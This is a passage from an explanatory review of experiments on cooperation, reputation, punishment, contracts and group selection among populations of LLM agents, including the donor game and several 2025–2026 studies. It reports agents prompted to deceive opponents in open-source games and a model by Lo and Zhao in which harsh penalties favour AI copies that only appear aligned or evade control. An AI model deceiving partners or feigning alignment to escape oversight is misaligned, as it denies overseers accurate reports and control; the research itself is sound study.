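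The evolved strategies help show how the populations diverged. One Claude agent from the tenth generation opened by giving 62%. After that, it took a weighted average of the donations in the chain, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own donation, 19% on the next and 5% on the last. It then added 19 percentage points and capped the result at 89%, with some minor adjustments. A population of such agents would reach the cap by the third round. An agent that gives one more percentage point gets 0.76 points more from its next donor if that donor uses this strategy. The game doubles donations, so between equally rich agents each extra unit given brings back about 1.5.

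A GPT-4o agent from the same generation opened with 6%. Its rule was to give 7 percentage points more if any donor in the chain had given over 50%, but the agent itself never gave more than 42%. Agents that follow this rule can't give enough to trigger an increase in others, so a population of them would remain at 6%.

Each of these populations contained only one model, so the experiment was a kind of self-play. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, a podcast interview with both researchers, Vallinder described a variation that mixed four agents of each model. Its scores were only slightly higher than those of GPT-4o alone, and they declined a little over time. He thought the GPT-4o agents did well at first by exploiting the others, which then became less generous. Each new generation added two agents of each model, so selection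 could not remove GPT-4o from the population however badly its agents did.

Vallinder also tried changing the prompts, though not systematically. Explicit instructions to cooperate worked. Milder hints that cooperation would be returned had surprisingly little effect on GPT-4o, but giving all its agents the same cooperative personality had a strong effect. None of these changes made GPT-4o's cooperation increase over the generations.

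### Justified and unjustified refusals

When the chain shown to donors contained only the recipient's own last donation, cooperation rose less in the Claude populations, and the gains in the Gemini populations disappeared. Changing the multiplier on donations from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not qualitatively change the results for any of the three models.

The longer chain might help because agents use it to excuse justified refusals, as the stable norms require. Or it may help because a donor can judge the general level of generosity better from three donations than from one. Vallinder and Hughes left both possibilities open in the paper, but in the interview Hughes reported preliminary experiments that favour the second. Claude gave about equally little to agents that had refused a defector and to agents that had defected without that justification.

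The evolved Claude strategy described above does even worse. Suppose the recipient gave 30% last time and the last donation in the chain was 50%. The formula awards the recipient about 60% if the partner who received that 30% had itself given 80%, but only about 46% if that partner had given 10%. An agent that was stingy towards a generous partner therefore receives more than an agent that was equally stingy towards a stingy partner, which is the reverse of what all eight stable norms prescribe.

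Such a population can discourage ordinary free riders and still be fragile. Agents lose by giving less to misers, so those that give unconditionally have an advantage over those that punish. Ten generations may be too few for this weakness to matter, and readers could not detect it beforehand from the published averages.

Newer models may have better judgement. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked models to assess donors in described situations, then calculated how much cooperation their judgements would support. Most model families were moving from image scoring towards "simple standing", a norm that excuses refusing to help someone with a bad reputation. Only Llama 3.3 70B had a norm that could maximise cooperation when reputations are public. Nearly all the models also judged differently depending on the gender and apparent cultural background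 of the people involved, and their judgements varied even more with the context. Such variation can lead observers to disagree about who deserves help, which weakens indirect reciprocity. A model that correctly judges a refusal in a described situation may still not act on that judgement when it has to give up its own resources.

### An option to punish that Claude hardly used

In a second version of the game, donors could also spend x units to take 2x from the recipient. Average final resources rose somewhat for Claude agents, fell substantially for Gemini agents and changed little for GPT-4o agents. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%.

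Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can make use of costly punishment. Five runs contain 7,200 encounters if both games in each generation count, so a punishment rate of 0.06% amounts to about four punishments. These are unlikely to have removed many free riders. The threat of punishment may have deterred free riding, since the prompt reminded agents that others might punish them too. But Claude's runs varied so much that the difference between the five with punishment and the five without could also be due to chance.

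### Selection or generous newcomers

The paper examines three explanations for why cooperation rose in the Claude populations, using only the best run of each model. In those runs, average donations rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

Claude may simply have started out more generous. It did, but it was not far ahead of Gemini, whose donations grew much less.

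Claude's strategies may also have been better at withholding help from free riders, so that generous agents were more likely to survive. Only this explanation would attribute the rise to selection for cooperation. More generous agents were selected in six generations of the Claude run and in two of the GPT-4o run, and the authors call the effect quite weak for Claude. Ten coin tosses produce at least six heads 38% of the time and two or fewer about 5% of the time. The figures are therefore better evidence that selection worked against generosity among GPT-4o agents than that it favoured generosity among Claude agents.

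The remaining possibility is that Claude tends to make a strategy more generous when it rewrites one, and that GPT-4o does the opposite. Newcomers were often more generous than the survivors in Claude's run and less generous in GPT-4o's. If Claude's bias were strong enough, donations would rise even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes say they could not rule this out, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition to its own experiment for that reason.

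The newcomers also had reason to change their strategies deliberately. They knew the rules, were told to maximise their resources, and could read what the most successful agents had done. If a newcomer worked out that being generous would earn it more resources, its generosity would raise the cooperation curve even without selection or a tendency to rewrite strategies politely.

### Cooperation rates that the experiment did not report

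The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the experiment as a case study. According to the survey, Claude populations maintained cooperation of around 80–90% across generations, GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations had the lowest and most volatile rates, often below 60%.

None of these percentages appears in either version of the original paper, which reports average resources and, in places, the fraction that agents donated. The percentages also don't fit the paper's data. Claude's donors gave between 44% and 54% in the first generation, and two of its five populations never became cooperative. If GPT-4o's donors had given 70%, they would have finished with about 2,240 units, but the resource axis on the plot of its runs stops at 40. The survey also ranks GPT-4o above Gemini, although Gemini performed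 better.

The original paper does not report the share of decisions in which an agent gave anything. That share could be called a cooperation rate, and it might well be high for all three models, but it would be a weak measure of cooperation in a game where a donor can give just 1%. The survey reproduces the correct graph of final resources next to the incorrect text. Hughes is among the survey's many contributors, though according to the survey, authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim.

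### Newer models and gossip

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the full design with newer models, although Vallinder and Hughes released their code and a run cost about ten dollars at most. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) applied cultural evolution to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, but in games played by whole groups.

The closest recent work on reputation, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), does not include generations. Eight models played a donation game in which donors either gave or refused and no pair met twice. The models were told to maximise their own long-term payoff. In one condition, only the donor and recipient knew what the donor had done. In another, the recipient also sent everyone a message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

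Without gossip, six of the eight models never donated, while GPT-4o Mini donated 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, cooperation rates ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1, and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini reached 98%. These agents also gave less and less to an added agent that always defected. When the experimenters replaced the messages with a 0 or 1 without explaining which was good, cooperation dropped sharply.

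Zhu and colleagues also show that cooperation can be an equilibrium in this game if play continues indefinitely and agents value each round at least c/b times as much as the one before. If the game has a known last round, self-interested agents should refuse throughout, because refusing in the last round has no later consequences and the same reasoning then applies to every earlier round. The reasoning models mostly refused in that case, even with gossip, but some ordinary chat models kept donating.

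On these grounds Zhu and colleagues criticise the earlier experiment for using a finite game. Vallinder and Hughes did not reveal the number of rounds, however, which weakens the objection. The "infinite" game also lasted only eight rounds, since agents that always cooperated finished with a score of 4, at one point per donation, and so had donated four times each. In both experiments the agents could respond only to what they had been told about the future, whereas selection acts on the payoffs from the rounds actually played.

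Reputation may also be less effective than some other mechanisms for newer models. *CoopEval* compared it with repetition, contracts and mediators who act on the players' behalf, and found that contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation among capable models.

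## Punishment, contracts and shared norms

Memory and reputation make cooperation advantageous by changing who receives help. A rule can instead change the payoffs directly, for example by fining agents that defect. Selection then favours the strategies with the highest new payoffs, so whoever sets the rule also influences how the population evolves.

### A fine on defectors

Take the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, played between strangers who meet once, and suppose that every defector pays a fine F per encounter. If the cooperators' share is x, cooperators average 3x − 1 and defectors average 3x − F. Cooperators are ahead whenever the fine exceeds 1, and the replicator equation becomes

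dx/dt = (F − c) x(1 − x)

With a fine of 1.5 on every defector, cooperators grow from 10% of the population to 94% in ten time units. If only some defectors are fined, the effect depends on the average fine per defector. A fine of 1.5 imposed on 60% of defectors averages 0.9, so defection still has the higher payoff.

A large enough fine turns the social dilemma into a harmony game. Unconditional cooperators then do as well as conditional ones, so selection no longer preserves the ability to recognise a defector. If the fine alone sustains cooperation, removing it lets defectors spread again as fast as they did before. The fine can also lower average payoffs at first. If nobody receives the money, a population with 10% cooperators averages −1.15 per encounter, compared with 0.2 without the fine.

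### Who pays for punishing

So far the fine has cost nothing to impose. Suppose instead that some cooperators act as punishers, each paying 1 to fine any defector it meets 3. If punishers make up a share y of the population, a defector loses 3y on average. In a population of only punishers and defectors, punishers are ahead when

3y > 1 + (1 − y)

Punishers bear the cost of donating plus the cost of punishing the defectors they meet, so they spread only once they exceed half the population. Raising the fine to 6 at the same cost to the punisher lowers this threshold to 2/7, about 29%, but a few punishers among many defectors still do worse than the defectors.

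Cooperators that never punish benefit from the fines without giving up any of their own payoff to impose them, so they earn more than punishers as long as any defectors remain. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. Once the defectors have gone, the two kinds of cooperator earn the same, and non-punishers can increase by chance. When punishers fall below a third of the population, the average fine drops below 1 and defectors can return.

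In Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 model, "moralists" punish defectors, agents that fail to punish defectors, and agents that fail to punish those non-punishers, so refusing to punish is itself penalised. But the enforced behaviour doesn't have to be useful. Moralists who punished every donation could keep donations at zero. Boyd and Richerson acknowledged this in their paper's title, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups".

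Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested these strategies with eight agents built on Llama 3 70B. The agents met in groups of four at a pub or a café and split the bill. Each could cooperate by ordering a budget meal or defect by ordering a premium one, which passed part of its cost to the others. Besides moralists and ordinary punishers, the population included "easy-going" cooperators, who never punished, and "reluctant" ones, who defected until someone punished them and cooperated from then on. After each meal, strategies spread as agents imitated one another based on payoffs.

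The experimenters did six runs of ten meals each, one for each combination of two starting mixes and three punishment settings. When they did not specify what punishment cost, reluctant cooperators took over from both starting mixes. When they set the ratio of the fine to the punisher's cost at 3:1 or 6:1, only punishers and moralists were left. That fits Boyd and Richerson's theory, but a single run per condition is weak evidence, and the authors call their results preliminary. Moralists took over completely at 6:1 from one starting mix and at 3:1 from the other, and shared the population with punishers in the other two runs with a set ratio. Both types earn the same once there is nobody to punish, so these differences are probably due to chance.

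The language model had little influence on the outcome. Agents always ordered the meal that their assigned strategy required, and a formula determined who copied whom. The model's judgement mattered most when it had to set the punishment costs, and in those runs punishment failed. The authors suspect the penalties it chose were too small. The runs also could not show whether cooperators who don't punish would eventually undermine those who do, because there was only one such cooperator at the start and no mutation could bring the strategy back once that agent had switched.

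The charts from these runs also track strategies rather than orders. Once punished, a reluctant cooperator orders the budget meal indefinitely, so its strategy could take over a population without every meal being premium.

### Norms chosen by vote

The agents in these examples know what counts as defection, but those in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) had to work it out. They fished from a shared lake without being told how effort, punishment and regrowth determined their payoffs. Each agent chose how hard to fish, consumed a fixed amount, and could give up some of its payoff to punish another. It also saw how some of its peers had fared. At the end of each round, the agents proposed norms in ordinary language and voted on which to adopt.

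The fish regrow by r × R × (1 − R/K), where R is the stock left after fishing and K is the most the lake can hold. Regrowth is fastest at half capacity, where it equals rK/4. A harsh environment with r = 0.2 can sustain a total catch of 5% of capacity per round, and a rich one with r = 0.6 can sustain 15%. A catch of 10% would empty the first lake and leave fish unused in the second. Restraint can be fatal in the rich lake, because agents that catch less than they consume eventually starve.

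Gupta and colleagues started populations with altruistic norms such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", selfish norms, or a mixture. A run ended when the stock collapsed, the first agent starved or 50 rounds had passed. They tested seven models, with ten runs per condition:

| | Harsh environment (r = 0.2) | Rich environment (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o survived longer with altruistic starts | DeepSeek-R1 often neared 50 rounds; Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically stopped near 30 |
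| Smaller models | Collapsed early from any start | Often survived longer with selfish starts; altruistic ones sometimes starved |

In the harsh environment, the differences were small, and only one pair of models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, differed significantly in a direct comparison. In the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 significantly outlasted every other model. It kept adjusting its target for fishing effort and cautiously raised it after round 40, whereas GPT-4o barely changed its target.

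The researchers then removed imitation, voting or both for three of the models. Populations survived 16.2 rounds on average with neither, 17.6 with imitation alone and 27.1 with voting alone. The average over all four versions was 21.0, which implies about 23 rounds with both. Voting seems to have helped much more than imitation, and adding imitation to voting may have done harm. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents copy short-term winners, who may be the ones overfishing the shared lake. The benefit of voting also depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o survived only 16.7 rounds, while the other two averaged 32.3.

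This comparison varied imitation and voting but not punishment. The evidence that punishment helps comes from simpler, rule-based agents, whose stocks collapsed sooner when the experimenters switched punishment off at round 15. Selection among the LLM agents was also weaker than "imitation" suggests, because each agent read about its peers' results and decided for itself what to change, rather than having a peer's strategy copied into it. The experiment therefore mainly tests learning and collective choice.

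### Contracts and mediators

A contract can change payoffs without requiring any agent to pay for punishment, although someone still has to enforce it. Suppose both agents in the donation game agree that a defector will pay t to a partner that cooperates. Against a cooperator, an agent then earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. Against a defector, it earns t − 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases if t exceeds 1, the same threshold as for the fine, but here the payment compensates the exploited partner.

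A mediator plays for agents that delegate their decision to it. It can announce that it will cooperate if both agents delegate and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If its partner delegates, an agent earns 2 by delegating too and 0 by defecting on its own. If the partner does not delegate, the mediator defects for the agent, which is the best reply to whatever the partner plays. Delegating is therefore never worse than playing alone.

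*CoopEval* compared contracts and mediation with repetition and reputation in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the public goods game, each player can contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price, and the one who names the lower price gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All were told to maximise their own points. For contracts and mediation, each agent proposed a design, then the agents voted and played under the winning proposal.

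The table gives average payoffs over the four games, scaled so that 0 is what agents earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. The first column weights the six models equally, and the second shows the result after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.23 | not calculated |
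| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

*CoopEval* reports that selection led to cooperative outcomes 90% to 100% of the time under these mechanisms, but the figures in the table are payoffs rather than counts of cooperative acts.

Reputation did worst even though it can in theory sustain full cooperation in all four games. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history, so a good record brought no reward. Payoffs fell further when agents also saw how a partner's earlier partners had behaved. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, by contrast, this extra information had helped Claude. The difference may come from the models, the games or the way the prompts presented the records.

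### How much of the gain comes from selection

The mechanisms raised the score by 0.52 to 0.73 before any selection took place. Selection then added 0.40 with repetition, 0.30 with mediation and 0.20 with contracts, so the mechanisms account for more than half of the total gain in each case. They also determine whether selection increases or reduces cooperation, since selection without a mechanism made the population slightly worse off.

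*CoopEval* calculates selection from payoffs that the researchers had already measured. The calculation changes the population shares of six fixed models, but no agent plays again and no new strategy appears. Cooperation rises mainly because models that handle a mechanism badly lose their share. GPT-4o does poorly with or without a mechanism. In the unmodified games it cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, and the other models exploited it. Under mediation it often failed to delegate, and sometimes it identified the best choice but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

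These results are good evidence that cooperation can withstand competition from the other models tested, but weaker evidence that it would withstand continued evolution, which could produce agents that specialise in writing misleading contracts or exploiting a mediator. The calculation also starts from equal shares of all six models. A population that began with mostly defectors might stay that way, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

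### Agents that read each other's code

A contract needs an enforcer because an agent could otherwise promise to cooperate and then defect. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move, so the code can serve as the commitment. For example, a program can cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. Two copies will cooperate even in a single encounter, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

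*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether language models understand such programs. Given the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model had to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the experimenters had replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

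They then had agents built on Kimi K2 write programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and gain a point for each coin they take of their own colour. If a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. One type of agent tried to maximise its payoff without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, a second used deception where that helped, and a third simply maximised its payoff. Each match had ten rounds of programming, and from the second round on, the agents could read the opponent's previous program before writing a new one.

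The shares of the three types then changed under replicator dynamics, according to their average payoffs. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting shares. Reading an opponent's code therefore does not guarantee that cooperative agents take over. A stable deceptive population may still defect little, since two deceptive agents may cooperate with each other.

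Transparency may also have mattered less than the design suggests. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and relied increasingly on variants of tit-for-tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation may have done well in that game because such strategies are easy to write, so repeated play could explain much of the result.

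### Rewards from people

People can also change the payoffs by choosing which AI systems to support. Lo and Zhao (2026) model this mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Their unit of selection is a lineage, such as a family of models that share weights and infrastructure. An "aligned" copy spends a fraction c of its resources on serving people, while a "self-directed" copy spends everything on replication. People reward aligned copies with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s. The reward B is a fraction of what a copy normally earns.

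If normal earnings are 1, an aligned copy gets 1 − c + sB on average and a self-directed one gets 1 + (1 − s)B. Alignment takes over completely if s is above 1/2 and

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

This resembles the conditions for repetition and reputation, because the benefit again has to reach the right agents often enough to make up for the resources they give up. If alignment uses 10% of an agent's resources and people identify it correctly 75% of the time, the reward must be at least 20% of normal earnings. At 55% accuracy, it must be at least 100%, and if people are only guessing, no reward is large enough.

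Some alignment can survive even without such rewards, if people are more likely to restore aligned copies after a failure that hits the whole lineage. Suppose such a failure has a 2% chance of occurring in each generation, alignment again carries a 10% disadvantage, and lineages cannot restore themselves. With perfect targeting, selection favours aligned behaviour 20% of the time. If targeting accuracy falls to about 86%, selection favours no aligned behaviour. Even with perfect targeting, alignment disappears once a lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches about a fifth of people's capacity to restore it.

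Lo and Zhao also consider penalties for copies that people judge to be self-directed. Self-direction remains advantageous if the penalty is too weak. Because evaluation is imperfect, a penalty that is too strong can favour copies that only appear aligned or that evade control. Alignment that depends on such penalties can erode once they end, as cooperation does in the donation game when the fine ends.

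In this model, the second-order problem also arises among people. Evaluating AI systems takes effort, and if everyone benefits equally from the resulting alignment, people who don't evaluate do better than those who do. Selection then eliminates the evaluators, and alignment disappears. Evaluators can persist if they keep enough of the benefit to outweigh their effort and if enough people evaluate at the start to make alignment advantageous.

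## Group size and competition between groups

In the experiments so far, selection acted on single agents, which were copied according to their own payoffs. Selection can also act on whole groups if successful groups grow and split while others disappear. Defectors earn more than cooperators inside any group, but groups of cooperators earn more than groups of defectors, so the two levels of selection have opposite effects on cooperation. Biologists call selection at the higher level group selection, and use the term multilevel selection when they consider both levels.

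### Losing in every group and gaining overall

In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, twenty agents are split into two groups of ten. Group A has nine cooperators and one defector, and group B has one cooperator and nine defectors. Agents play only with members of their own group, and the number of copies each agent leaves is 2 plus its average payoff.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
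| Cooperators at the start | 9 of 10 (90%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Copies per cooperator | 3.67 | 1.00 | 3.40 |
| Copies per defector | 5.00 | 2.33 | 2.60 |
| Cooperators afterwards | 33 of 38 (87%) | 1 of 22 (5%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |

Defectors do better in both groups, so the cooperators' share falls in both. Their share of the whole population still rises, because group A, where most cooperators live, grows to 38 while group B grows to only 22. If the shares inside the groups had stayed the same, this difference in growth would have added 10.7 percentage points to the cooperators' overall share. The defectors' advantage inside the groups reduces that gain by 4 points, to 6.7. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, divides any such change into these two parts.

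The condition from the first section gives the same answer. On average, 80% of a cooperator's partners are cooperators, compared with 20% of a defector's. The difference of 0.6 exceeds c/b, which is one third. Kin selection, in which help goes mostly to relatives that carry the same trait, also works by bringing cooperators together. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* treats it as equivalent to modern group selection. The same paper criticises explanations that mention only the success of cooperative groups and ignore what cooperators lose within those groups.

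If the groups in the example stay separate, the cooperators' overall share peaks at about 68% in the fourth generation and then falls. By then group A contains more than 90% of all agents, and defectors are still increasing inside it. Cooperation can persist only if groups with few or no defectors keep forming.

### How many groups it takes

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak modelled one such process in 2006. Their population consists of m groups with at most n members each. Agents reproduce in proportion to their fitness, and offspring stay in the parent's group. When a group outgrows its limit, it usually loses a random member, but occasionally it splits in two and a random group disappears to keep the number of groups at m. Groups of cooperators grow faster and so split more often, although the model includes no direct comparison between groups.

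If selection is weak and splitting is rare, a single cooperator is more likely to take over than a variant with no effect on fitness when

b/c > 1 + n/m

When groups rarely split, one type has almost always taken over a group before it splits. The cooperator must therefore first take over its own group, where its chance is below the neutral 1/n by a fraction proportional to (n − 1)c + b. Its group must then replace the m − 1 groups of defectors, where its chance is above the neutral 1/m by a fraction proportional to (m − 1)(b − c). Selection favours cooperation if the second quantity is larger. This condition is equivalent to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), which is nearly the same as the simpler formula when there are many groups.

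With b = 3 and c = 1, a population divided into groups of four needs at least five groups (20 agents in total), and one divided into groups of 64 needs at least 35 (2,240 agents). Migration raises these minimums because a single defector that moves into a cooperative group can take it over.

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, a successful group is more likely to split but no less likely to disappear. *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (2016) made group extinction selective too, which lowered the critical ratio of b to c by 50% to 80%, depending on the circumstances. In *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach* (2019), selection between groups depended heavily on enough randomness within them. If every group had the same mix of agents, selection between groups would have no differences to act on.

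These formulas are only a rough guide to experiments with LLM agents, because selection in those experiments can be strong, as when the experimenter deletes half the population every generation, and the groups may never split.

### The same games with 4 or 64 players

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, by Richard Willis, Jianing Zhao, Yali Du and Joel Leibo, tested agents in larger groups. As in the two-player experiments by Willis and colleagues, models wrote whole strategies in advance and then turned them into code. In the February 2026 version, six models each wrote 512 strategies when instructed to take a "collective" attitude and 512 when instructed to take an "exploitative" one. The May revision used three models, described each attitude with four synonyms, and replaced the label "exploitative" with "selfish".

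Each of the three games lasts 20 rounds. In the public goods game, each agent keeps 1 or contributes it each round, and contributions are doubled and divided equally among the group. Everyone earns 2 a round if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and an agent that does not contribute always gets 1 more than one that does. In the common-pool game, agents harvest a stock that regrows. Each can harvest 2 every round if all show restraint, but if all harvest intensively, each gets 4 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

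Group size changes the incentives in these games before any selection takes place. In a group of n, a contributor to the public good gets back 2/n of the 1 unit it contributes, so its net loss is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. In the common-pool game, an agent that always harvests intensively while the others always show restraint earns about 46 over the 20 rounds in a group of four and 79 in a group of 64, compared with 40 if it had shown restraint too. It gains much less in the small group because it depletes a stock on which its own later harvests depend. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) gives the standard definition of altruism as behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's. By that definition, restraint requires less altruism in a small group.

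Retaliation is also weaker in large groups. In the May version, agents saw how many others had cooperated but not which ones, so an agent that stopped contributing hurt cooperators as much as defectors. When one player withholds a contribution in a 64-player public goods game, each defector loses only 1/32 of a unit, whereas a defector in the two-player donation game loses the full benefit b.

Claude's most typical collective strategy for the public goods game cooperated in the first round and kept cooperating as long as at least half the other players did. As cooperation among the others fell below half, it cooperated less often, but never less than a quarter of the time. Its typical selfish strategy defected in the first two rounds and the last. In between, it cooperated with some probability if at least two others had cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defected.

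GPT-5 Mini's strategies failed for a different reason in the larger collective-risk games. Some were written for a fixed schedule, such as even-numbered players contributing in even-numbered rounds, although the prompt ruled this out. When the other players did not follow the schedule, these strategies defected as punishment.

### When users copy successful users

The researchers then modelled selection as a choice made by users. The February simulation has 512 users, who start evenly divided among the twelve combinations of model and instruction. Each agent plays four games in randomly drawn groups. The 64 most successful users keep their combinations, and each of the others copies the combination of a user chosen with probability proportional to payoff. One copy in ten then mutates. A run stops when one combination reaches 75% of the population or after 200 generations. In the May version,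 selection strength determines how strongly payoff differences affect whether one user copies another.

The February columns below show the number of runs, out of 100, in which a collective combination was the most common at the end, and the final welfare. The May columns show the final share of users with a collective instruction, and welfare, when each agent played 16 games per generation. The paper reports only minimal differences from its main simulations, in which each agent played four. Welfare ranges from 0% (the worst possible average payoff) to 100% (the best).

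| Game | Group size | Collective wins, February | Welfare, February | Collective share, May | Welfare, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 0 | 20% | 40% | 63% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 0 | 52% | 19% | 57% |
| Common pool | 4 | 100 | 73% | 54% | 90% |
| Public goods | 64 | 0 | 12% | 10% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 0 | 20% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 64 | 0 | 5% | 20% | 14% |

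Groups of 64 ended up mostly selfish, with low welfare, in all three games. Small groups preserved cooperation in the common-pool game in both versions, and to some extent in the public goods game in the May version. The instructions started out evenly split, and a final share of 40% or 54% is not far from that. In the February simulations with groups of four, no combination reached 75%, so each winner was the most common one after 200 generations.

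The winning model varied more than the winning attitude. Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies won 298 of the 300 February runs with groups of 64. In the May simulations, GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies had the largest share in the public goods and collective-risk games at that size, while Claude's were slightly ahead in the common-pool game.

In the collective-risk game, welfare is lowest when a group falls one contributor short of the threshold, because all the contributions are then wasted. A group of 64 therefore scores 24% on the welfare scale if nobody contributes, and only 75% if everybody does, because half of them could have kept their money. The February populations scored 20% at that size, slightly less than if nobody had contributed.

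The instructions can also be a poor guide to behaviour, as in repeated play. In the May common-pool simulations with groups of four, 61% of users had a collective instruction under weak selection, and welfare was 83%. Under selection sixteen times as strong, the collective share fell to 12%, but welfare rose to 94%. Strategies that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had written under selfish instructions made up 87% of that population. They were far more likely to start by cooperating than the other models' selfish strategies, and they did well together in small groups.

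### Whether small groups worked through group selection

Willis and his co-authors attribute the common-pool result partly to group selection. Small groups are more likely to consist entirely of collective agents, and members of such groups earn much more, so many other agents imitate them. If half the population is collective, on average one in 16 random groups of four has only collective members. For groups of 64, the figure is one in 18 quintillion.

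But the groups in these simulations last for only one game, and users copy individual agents. When groups are drawn at random, as in the first section's well-mixed population, agents that always contribute to the public good earn less on average than agents that never do. The difference is exactly the net amount they lose by contributing, no matter how many all-collective groups form by chance. Collective agents are helped by the fact that many of the strategies are conditional, so they gain a lot from meeting one another and can limit their losses elsewhere. This is closer to reciprocity in repeated games than to Traulsen and Nowak's process.

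Tonini and Galke (2025) built a tournament of language agents around "super-additive cooperation", the theory that repeated interaction and competition between groups have a greater effect together than separately. Agents in the small common-pool groups interacted repeatedly, but the groups competed only in the sense that users could compare their payoffs.

Population size can affect selection independently of group size. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that selection favoured the lowest contributor when a single group of six was the whole population. In larger mixed populations at moderate and high risk, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share.

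### Newer models and older ones

The February version also reports that more recent models tend to produce worse outcomes for society than older ones when agents put individual gain first. One model wrote all the strategies in each group, and the mix of exploitative and collective instructions varied. When every user asked for exploitation in the public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies earned the minimum, whereas DeepSeek R1's still did well. In the common-pool game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini came close to the worst possible result unless most users asked for collective strategies. The older Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B earned more under the same conditions.

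The comparison does not isolate the effect of a model's age, because the models also differ in size and in whether they reason before answering, and no model appears alongside its own predecessor. Mistral 7B's collective and exploitative strategies were almost identical, so it avoided the worst outcomes partly by failing to do what users asked. Claude followed both instructions much more closely, and when all users wanted collective strategies, it was the only model to reach the highest possible welfare in the common-pool game at every group size. This suggests newer models may simply be better at carrying out either instruction, although GPT-5 Mini's two sets of strategies were not very distinct. The May version covers only current models and drops the comparison.

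In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the May study described in the section on repeated play, Zúñiga Bolívar notes an apparent tension with his own finding that cooperative strategies tend to survive selection in a population of twelve. He leaves open whether the selection process or the population size explains the difference. The number of players in each game may matter more than either. His agents met in pairs, so a reciprocator could retaliate specifically against the agent that had defected. The findings are also compatible, since a model can write very aggressive strategies that do badly against partners able to respond.

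### Selecting prompts by the success of the group

Luis Celiktemel, Edward Eichhorn and colleagues compared individual and group selection directly in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (June 2026). Their co-authors include Vallinder and Hughes, who ran the donor-game experiment. According to Huynh and colleagues, prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection.

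This result matches the theory's prediction and usefully complements the donor game, in which the richest agents survived however the rest of their population fared. If both treatments used the same model to rewrite prompts, a bias in the rewriting cannot by itself explain the difference between them. It could still explain much of the cooperation under group selection, if selection no longer removed the prompts that rewriting had made kinder. A neutral condition would help test this.

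Keeping prompts prosocial is also easier than making them prosocial in the first place. In Traulsen and Nowak's terms, a population of cooperative groups only has to resist new defectors, while a lone cooperator must first take over a group in which everyone else earns more.

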